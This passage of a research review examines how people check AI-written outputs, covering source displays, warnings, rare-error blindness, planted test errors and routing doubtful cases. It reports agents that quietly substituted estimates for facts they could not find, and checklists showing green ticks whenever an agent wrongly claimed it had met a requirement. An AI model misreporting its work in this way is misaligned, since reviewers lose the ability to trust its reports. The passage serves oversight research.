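With sources, participants caught about 32% of wrong answers, up from 22%, but adding an explanation removed most of that gain. Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people catch errors. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants were right about 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it was consistent. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers may get fewer such clues.

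Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Some of this difference may come from who chose to click. Across all questions with sources, those who opened one took about twice as long. Each link led to a whole web page, where participants had to find the relevant fact themselves.

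Just seeing that an answer had sources seems to have made people more confident. When wrong answers had no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although participants opened a source only 28% of the time. Some wrote that sources made the answers more credible. The link to the heart scan request in the discharge summary could reassure a doctor in the same way.

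This added confidence didn't clearly lead to more missed errors. People who didn't open the sources caught 24.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 19.5% for people who had no sources. But all the links in this experiment were real and relevant, which isn't always true of AI citations.

Showing the evidence in place removes the need to search a whole document. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this with SymGen, which uses symbolic placeholders to fill in values from a table. Sixty online workers checked summaries of basketball games against the game statistics. In some summaries, the researchers replaced one number with another statistic of nearly the same value. For half of the summaries, workers could hover over a number to see the table entry it came from.

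With this feature, workers decided 20% faster on average but were no better at finding errors. They also felt slightly more confident and found the task easier. The models in this study are old, but the result depends more on how people check numbers than on which model wrote the text.

People also took less time with the CSIRO passages than with the full article, and caught about as many errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who can find errors faster should usually both finish sooner and catch more of them, but in these two experiments the benefit seems to have been almost entirely saved time.

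The CSIRO catch rates also come from people who looked at the evidence. Participants had to click a button to see the passages beside an answer, and the researchers excluded a participant's results for an article if that person had opened the evidence for fewer than four of its five answers. If a doctor read the passages behind a random half of the 40 claims in a summary, caught 81% of the errors in those claims and caught none in the rest, the doctor would find about 40% of all the errors, no better than the group with AI explanations.

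### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent that works through many web pages produces far more evidence than a reviewer can read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues describe three studies at Microsoft of how to display an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave tasks to a web-browsing agent and could see a log of its steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants who got these results noticed. The evidence was in the log, which participants found long and repetitive.

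The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with citations to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Based on the reported percentages, participants caught 9 of 23 errors with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants took longest with the checklist, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two.

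People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible plan without showing whether the agent carried out each step correctly. Evidence could also mislead people. One participant justified relying on the agent by saying "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this new version and the ordinary log. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new version and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new version and 72.9% with the ordinary log, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study.

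The reported averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting two correct results that they had rejected with the old display. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one.

The check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. Participants could open the screenshots behind it, but by then they had already seen the requirement marked as met.

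### Doubts that don't lead to changes

Showing more evidence can make reviewers doubt an AI without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written texts about Mars missions, each around 300 words. While editing, participants could question a chatbot about the four source papers. With the ordinary interface, they could click on part of an answer to see the source passage. PaperTrail, the new interface, split the answers into claims and matched them with evidence from the papers. It also marked unsupported claims and listed points the answers had left out.

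Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7 instead of 4.22, but they edited the texts about as much. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the finished texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface. Participants' confidence in their own work didn't change significantly either.

Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the chatbot was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and several wanted to read the papers before editing.

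The amount of editing is only a rough measure of review, because someone could fix more errors with the same number of changes. The researchers didn't count the errors people caught. PaperTrail also marked the chatbot's answers rather than the text under review, so participants had to work out what a doubtful answer meant for that text. Even so, lack of time is also common in hospital work, and more detailed evidence is unlikely to help a doctor who has no time to act on it.

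### Whether professionals respond in the same way

The participants in the CSIRO, DeepMind, Kim and SymGen experiments all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had little at stake, and most had no special knowledge of the subject. A doctor might notice a wrong apixaban dose without opening any source, but might also accept a familiar-looking dose too quickly. The catch rates may therefore not apply to professionals. The time savings are more likely to apply, because even an expert can read a short passage faster than they can find it in a long record.

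Doctors can be much more resistant to AI advice than the public. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment, dermatologists judged cases and then saw an AI's advice. They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (85.6%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10.0%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right. In another study, members of the public sorting artworks by period followed an AI's advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong.

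These dermatologists were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. However, they already had their own answers to defend, which a doctor reviewing a finished draft may not have.

How a model presents its advice can also change how often doctors follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians saw a model's suggested diagnoses for radiology cases. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 25–31% of the time if the model gave its standard answer or reasoned step by step, but 63–80% of the time if it was the first choice in a list of possible diagnoses. A list may make it seem that someone has already considered the alternatives. All three formats came with explanations, so the comparison didn't test whether physicians would have done better without one.

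### Showing what the output left out

Showing source passages beside claims doesn't reveal omissions, but software can also search the source for important sentences that the output doesn't cover. *CARE* (2026) describes such a system for medical summaries and a preliminary test with three clinicians, all co-authors. They read the source and an AI-written summary, then marked the important sentences missing from the summary.

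Without the system's suggestions, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With them, the figure was 79.0%, but this seems to include omissions that the software pointed out, whether or not the clinician marked them. The share that clinicians found themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't record which suggestions the clinicians accepted, and no clinician scored the edited summaries. In the 82-year-old's case, the system might show the doctor the pending tuberculosis culture, but the doctor would still have to decide that it belonged in the letter and add it.

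## How warnings, clean results and rare errors affect the reviewer's attention

The reviewer of a checked output also sees the results of the checks. Suppose software has marked two of the 40 claims in the 82-year-old's discharge summary in orange. One is the ultrasound result, which links only to the request for the scan, so the mark leads the doctor to a real error. The other is her weight, which is correct, so the doctor wastes a minute confirming it. The remaining 38 claims are unmarked, and nothing on the page mentions the tuberculosis culture. The doctor may take the lack of further warnings to mean that the rest of the summary is fine.

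### What warnings add

Because most claims are correct, even a fairly good checker can give more false warnings than true ones. The most lenient of the AI judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected about 18% of good citations. At that rate, a summary with 39 correct claims and one wrong one would get about seven false warnings and at most one true one. After a few such summaries, a doctor might start to ignore the warnings.

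Warnings can still help on balance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three models from different families.

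Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. In the same team's earlier trial of 44 physicians, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The ratings may have offset about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

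The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether physicians resisted more of the bad advice or made better use of the good advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false. If all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light would make the physician more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

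Warnings can also cover omissions. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* described a field experiment with business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture. They had 70 hours to write two company profiles from ChatGPT drafts. Some saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the draft, a list of anything ChatGPT had left out. Others also saw purple highlights on text that was probably right because it matched the prompt or known sources.

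| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and text that was probably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlights also missed more errors than people with them, by 31% in the first profile and 10% in the second. The purple highlights slowed people down a lot and didn't help them find more omissions, perhaps because they stopped to read text that needed no attention. This suggests that software should mark only the problems in a letter and leave the roughly 36 supported claims unmarked.

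Even with the list in front of them, reviewers dealt with only about half of the omissions. They may have judged some of the missing items unimportant. A real tool would probably do worse than this one, because people helped prepare the highlights. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't report how many of these errors reviewers caught. That figure would have shown whether the highlights drew attention away from the rest of the text.

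### When the software marks nothing

Research on mammograms shows what people miss when software gives no warning. Computer-aided detection programs mark areas of an X-ray that might contain a cancer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained young volunteers to recognise cancers and then showed them 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Red boxes stood in for the software's marks. Of the 100 mammograms with a cancer, 60 had a box around it, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box. The volunteers knew that boxes could be wrong or missing.

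When the boxes appeared together with the images, volunteers in one experiment missed 6% of the cancers inside a box but 29% of cancers overall. This implies they missed roughly 40% or more of the cancers with no box or a misplaced one. They did worst when there was no box.

A misplaced mark can draw attention away from the real problem. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area first and the rest of the image less. In one of its experiments, a misplaced mark also made people more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump. A warning on the ultrasound claim might similarly lead the doctor to read the follow-up plan less carefully. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the mark with a written message beside the image, which is closer to how software would report on a document. Changing the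 message also affected how well people detected cancers.

Kunar then had volunteers search each mammogram and give an answer before the boxes appeared. They missed 21% of cancers instead of 29%, and raised no more false alarms. But the improvement came from images with a misplaced box, and there was no clear difference for cancers with no box. Their second look took only about half a second, so they can't have searched again thoroughly. Apparently they doubted their first answer when a box was in the wrong place, but had no reason to when there was no box.

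When volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes, they did so for only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but had fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

Studies of face matching, as when a passport officer compares a traveller with a photograph, give similar results. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled, for example, as "same identity". Across three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. A false "same identity" label is like a "supported" label on a false claim, because both wrongly indicate that there is no problem to find.

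A long run of correct labels can also change how people judge. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked two groups of about 55 Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. They judged each pair first without help and then again with face recognition software that was right every time. One group saw only the label "match" or "mismatch", while the other saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

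Both groups improved by about the same amount, although nobody equalled the software's perfect score. But people who saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match", and so more likely to call two different people a match. This shift appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the judgements they made before seeing the verdict. They also became as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones, while people who saw the scores were more cautious about borderline pairs.

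A doctor who sees "supported" beside nearly every claim could develop the same habit. Showing a score instead might help, but only if the score distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. The software's scores separated matches from mismatches perfectly in this experiment, but the confidence scores that Ahuja tested on summaries of company filings were barely better than chance.

### Why people miss rare errors

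People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without any software, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Kunar summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect also occurs among professionals. When other researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal work, trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

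Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect with two thresholds. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates the first threshold from a person's ability to recognise errors. Let H be the share of errors that a reviewer flags and F the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

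sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold of 0 flags 84% of errors and 16% of correct claims. If the threshold rises to 0.5, the reviewer flags 69% of errors and 7% of correct claims. Misses nearly double, from 16% to 31%, although the reviewer can tell errors from correct claims as well as before.

Raising the threshold makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. When 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who never flags anything is right 99% of the time. But if missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at that error rate is neutral. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes. If a false alarm wastes five, the ratio is about 120, so the reviewer should flag claims slightly more readily than at the neutral threshold, even though errors are rare.

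There is strong evidence that rarity raises people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no clear effect on how well they told targets from non-targets. Professionals weren't clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average effect.

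The role of earlier stopping is less certain. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that it doesn't explain the misses in displays that change as people watch. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Stopping early also isn't always a mistake. Under Lijo's formula, a reviewer who knows that errors are rare should spend less time looking for them.

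### How far these findings apply to documents

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, such as a mammogram, stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older experiments on vigilance. A discharge summary also stays on the screen until the doctor decides to stop reading.

But a document reviewer has to do more than recognise a target. The doctor can't tell a wrong apixaban dose from a right one without checking the medication chart, and the missing tuberculosis culture isn't on the page. The doctor also looks for many kinds of error at once, whereas most laboratory searches have one or two kinds of target.

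The effect of rarity also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They also describe experiments on road hazards and face matching in which rarity increased misses only when people got feedback. Doctors seldom find out which errors they missed in a letter, so rarity might affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, because people widened their idea of what counted as a target. A doctor who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start correcting trivial wording.

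Errors in raw drafts may also be too common for the effect to matter much. Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of notes from AI scribes, while most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of trials. Checked outputs are more likely to fall within that range because the software has already removed many errors.

A direct test would have doctors review sets of letters in which a half, a tenth or a hundredth contained the same kinds of error, and count the errors they missed. The studies in the meta-analysis used medical images, baggage scans, objects, shapes and letters of the alphabet, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test with documents.

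### Errors that pass the checks

In the closest test, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it was wrong and failed an automated check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

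In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
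|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in other ways. Nearly everyone did some checking, but in 23 tasks their checks were only general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but they didn't understand it. One participant said of the tests and the automated check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

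Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unfixed. Review time was a better guide to whether they had missed one, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A hospital could therefore learn more from review times than from asking doctors how sure they felt.

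The study also hints at how long a warning keeps people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this pattern held for discharge summaries, a doctor who had just caught a wrong dose would read the next letter carefully, but one clean letter could undo the effect.

These samples are very small, with the 24 tasks coming from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but it was only just statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.046). Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it needs to be tested in a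 larger experiment.

### Planting test errors

After seeing how their first three programs had performed, participants in the coding study fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks targeted the right risk. Practice may explain part of the gain, but feedback on missed errors probably helped too.

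Reviewers can get such feedback regularly if someone plants known errors in the material they review. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the threat was a test. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T among L-like shapes, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Spreading the added displays through the session worked about as well as presenting them in one block.

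This seems to happen because planted targets make targets feel common, which may also explain why feedback can have opposite effects. Feedback on every real case mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, while feedback on only the planted cases reminds people that there often is something to find.

But the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter researchers planted most often. In a fourth, detection of the commonly planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. If a hospital planted only wrong doses, its doctors would probably get better at finding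 wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing test result.

The same limit applies when a hospital plants errors to measure its reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that such tests measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that were planted. The tests would still provide information that is often lacking, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them for the people who review AI agents' actions. Testers have already planted failures to see what AI monitors miss, but no one has published a similar test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

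Planted targets don't always improve performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested them against double reading, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. With planted targets, only one person examined each real image, and readers used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

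The results were unclear when the targets were simple letters. When the targets were shapes that looked more like tumours, people found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, and the comparison was with two readers rather than one, so the result doesn't show that planted targets are useless for a doctor who works alone.

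Planted targets may work best when an error is obvious once someone looks at it. The T in Becker's displays was hard to find but easy to recognise, whereas Chen and Howe's imitation tumours were easy to confuse with the background. A wrong dose is like the T because the reviewer can confirm it against the medication chart. It is harder to judge whether three months is too long to wait for a blood test, so planting such errors might mainly produce more false alarms. But a false alarm in a letter usually leads only to a second look, whereas in breast screening a healthy woman is called back for tests.

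Planting errors also takes time. Becker and colleagues used one test display for every five real ones. On the ward that discharges 20 patients a day, the same ratio would add four test letters a day, or 24 minutes of review at six minutes each. Fewer might be enough, but the experiments don't show how few. The system would also have to reveal and remove each planted error before the letter left the hospital.

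### Forced checks, breaks and choice of reviewer

Simply making people search for longer doesn't seem to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering, splitting each display into two parts, and showing people which areas they hadn't yet looked at. Requiring reviewers to keep a discharge summary open for six minutes would probably also do little by itself.

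Changing the question has worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was the target. A hospital could ask the doctor to name the claim most likely to be wrong and then open its source. Unlike the people in the search experiment, the doctor would have new evidence when deciding whether the chosen claim was actually wrong.

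Participants in the coding study found 26 of the 28 defects they fixed by testing a particular risk, which also supports specific checks over general ones. For the discharge summary, the system could require the doctor to confirm the apixaban dose against the latest chart entry and to list any pending results before seeing the draft's list. Listing the results first resembles Kunar's version in which people searched before the boxes appeared, and it makes the doctor think about omissions that no mark would reveal.

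Someone still has to choose which claims to check. If the software has passed 36 claims and the doctor must open five at random, each claim has only a 14% chance of being opened. Random checks can show how reliable the software is over many letters, but they are a poor way to catch a single dangerous error. Choosing claims by how much harm they could do if wrong makes more sense for that. No study seems to have directly tested either kind of forced check on clinical letters.

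There is even less evidence on breaks. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when a reviewer's performance has dipped and a break is due, but they didn't test this. If Dewis and colleagues are right about wandering attention, breaks could help. Kunar's volunteers had a break after every 200 images and still missed many cancers, but there was no comparison group without breaks.

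Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

People also differ widely in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all. In their own tests of 141 students, measures such as visual memory, sustained attention and performance on an easier search together explained more than half of the variation. An airport could use such tests when hiring screeners. A hospital has less choice of reviewer, because a doctor who treated the patient usually signs the discharge summary.

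## Combining automated checks with human review

When software fixes the errors it finds before a person reads the output, an error escapes only if both of them miss it:

escaped errors = N × s × r

N is the number of errors in the draft, s is the share of them that the software misses, and r is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer misses. The formula assumes that neither the software nor the reviewer introduces new errors.

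A hospital has to measure r on the errors that remain after the software has run. It can't reuse a result from testing its doctors on raw drafts, because the software removes the easy errors and also changes how the doctors read.

### A worked example

Suppose 25 discharge summaries contain 1,000 claims and 50 errors. Software can check for 40 of the errors, such as wrong doses. The other 10 are omissions and bad judgements. Doctors who review the raw drafts catch 75% of the checkable errors and 50% of the others, so they miss 10 + 5 = 15 errors.

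The hospital then adds a check that removes 95% of the checkable errors and none of the others, which leaves 12. Ten of these are of the harder kind, so doctors who read as carefully as before would miss 5.5 of the 12. That is more than the 3.6 they would miss at their overall rate for the raw drafts, where they caught 35 of the 50 errors, or 70%. If they have become less attentive and catch only 30% of the checkable errors and 20% of the others, they miss 9.4.

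The last column of the table counts each escaped omission or bad judgement as five times as harmful as a checkable error.

| Review | Checkable errors that escape | Omissions and bad judgements that escape | Total | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw draft | 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Checked, equally attentive doctors | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Checked, less attentive doctors | 1.4 | 8 | 9.4 | 41.4 |
| Checked, saved time spent on omissions and judgement | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 | 16.4 |

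When doctors are less attentive, the check reduces the number of escaped errors by more than a third, but it increases the harm whenever an omission or bad judgement is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as a checkable error.

In the last row, the doctors use the time the software saves to look for omissions and think about the plan, and they catch 70% of omissions and bad judgements. They need to catch only a third for the harm to be no greater than with raw drafts.

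The factor of five is only an assumption. A wrong dose of a blood thinner is checkable and can kill. The review *For the record* also reported that omissions were less likely than invented sentences to cause major harm. If checkable errors were five times as harmful as the others, the check would cut the harm from 55 to 15, even with less attentive doctors. A hospital should therefore weigh each error by how much it could harm the patient, whether or not it is checkable.

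A removal rate of 95% is also optimistic for some checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the pooled reviews by two AI models found only 56.7% of planted errors. If the hospital's check removed that share of the 40 checkable errors, the less attentive doctors would miss about 20 errors in total, more than they would with raw drafts.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

In the example, a doctor reviews every summary in full. Another design, called routing, sends people only the items for which the software's confidence is low. It works if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right.

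Jain and colleagues tested sending an AI checker's least confident verdicts to human reviewers, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Several online workers also rated each sentence, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6%. When the workers' verdict replaced the checker's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, accuracy rose to 89.3%, or to 91.3% if the workers could also see the evidence the checker had found. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave among the best results on these sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

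People reviewed only 15% of the sentences, but these contained nearly half of the checker's errors. The published figures imply that about 125 wrong verdicts remained among the sentences nobody reviewed, around three quarters of all the errors left after review. Better reviewers couldn't have caught those, because they didn't see the sentences where the checker's confidence was high.

Reviewers' decisions can provide a better measure of confidence than the model does. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of treatment, it decided whether the patient had started a new "line of therapy", which researchers use to select comparable patients for studies. Clinicians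 had already classified all 780 changes, so the team could simulate different ways of reviewing the model's decisions.

Their method groups similar changes together, such as adding a drug or restarting an old combination. It estimates the chance that a decision is wrong as

p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide changes of that type. If π is 20%, p also starts at 20%. After clinicians have reviewed 20 similar decisions and overturned one, p falls to 7.5%. Multiplying 1 − p across all of a patient's changes gives the confidence that the whole history is right. Clinicians first review the patients whose histories have the lowest confidence, and each round of review updates the estimates.

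The table shows how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of all patients still had an error. In practice nobody knows the true error rate, so a team would have to stop when the estimated rate reached 5%. The last column shows when that happened.

| Order of review | Reviewed when true error rate reached 5% | Reviewed when estimated rate reached 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | – |
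| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 84% |
| Confidence based on clinicians' decisions | 44.6% | 56% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | – |

The model's stated confidence was of little use because the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of its decisions. The clinician-based estimate was somewhat too cautious, since the true error rate was 2.1% when the estimated error rate reached 5%. The realistic saving is therefore closer to 44% of the review than to 55%.

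The simulation assumed that clinicians' decisions were always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. The task also suited the method because the same question kept recurring and the errors were concentrated in a few types of change. Changes involving high-dose chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors. A hospital could similarly group the claims in its summaries by type, such as doses, allergies and scan results. But omissions can't be given confidence scores, because there is no claim to score. To find more of them, the hospital would have to select whole summaries for fuller review, such as those for long stays with many tests.

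Disagreement between automated checkers also helps identify likely errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that claims that a system had accepted but an AI judge disputed were wrong more than twelve times as often as random claims. The remaining errors were mostly wrong numerical thresholds or recommendation strengths, which a simple comparison with the source could often catch.

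### Flags and risk scores in food-aid payments

Many systems flag possible errors and leave the correction to a person. An error can then escape in two ways, because the software may not flag it or the reviewer may not correct it after the flag:

escaped errors = N × [d(1 − f) + (1 − d)r]

Here d is the share of errors that the software flags, f is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, and r is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer misses.

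*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated such a system for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. States decide how much each household receives. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment errors reach 6% of the money it pays out. Experienced workers can cut errors by reviewing cases before payment, but no state has enough staff to review every case thoroughly.

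The simulation used federal records of cases in which auditors had already found the errors. It compared three designs:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers then search chosen parts of the riskiest cases, such as income. Each part takes ten minutes, with a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong.
- **AI flags.** A language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are real. Reviewers take five minutes per flag and correct 80% of the real errors.
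- **Both.** Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk scores brought 25 below that level, AI flags 19, and the combination 26. Where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

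AI flags failed in some states because the software had access only to what was in the file. It could detect a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant had never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of detectable errors before the state reached its target. Even flagging 80% of detectable errors and correcting 80% of those removes only 64% of them.

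These percentages and review times are assumptions. Nobody has measured how well a language model finds SNAP errors, and part of the sevenfold saving comes from assuming that checking a flag is quicker and more successful than an ordinary search. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, risk scores cost only 2.8 times as much as the combination. The combination still cost less in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions tested.

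The simulation also shows a weakness in the combined design, because reviewers who had checked the flags in a case didn't search the rest of it. A missed flag did less damage than a failed correction, since a case with no flags could still get an ordinary search later. When reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, but usually at a higher cost. A doctor makes the same mistake by correcting the orange ultrasound claim and then signing the letter without noticing that the tuberculosis culture is missing.

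AI agents often fail to act on warnings too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. The sample included only failures, so it leaves out runs in which a warning led to a correction. It still shows that a deployer should count corrections as well as flags.

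### One reader or two

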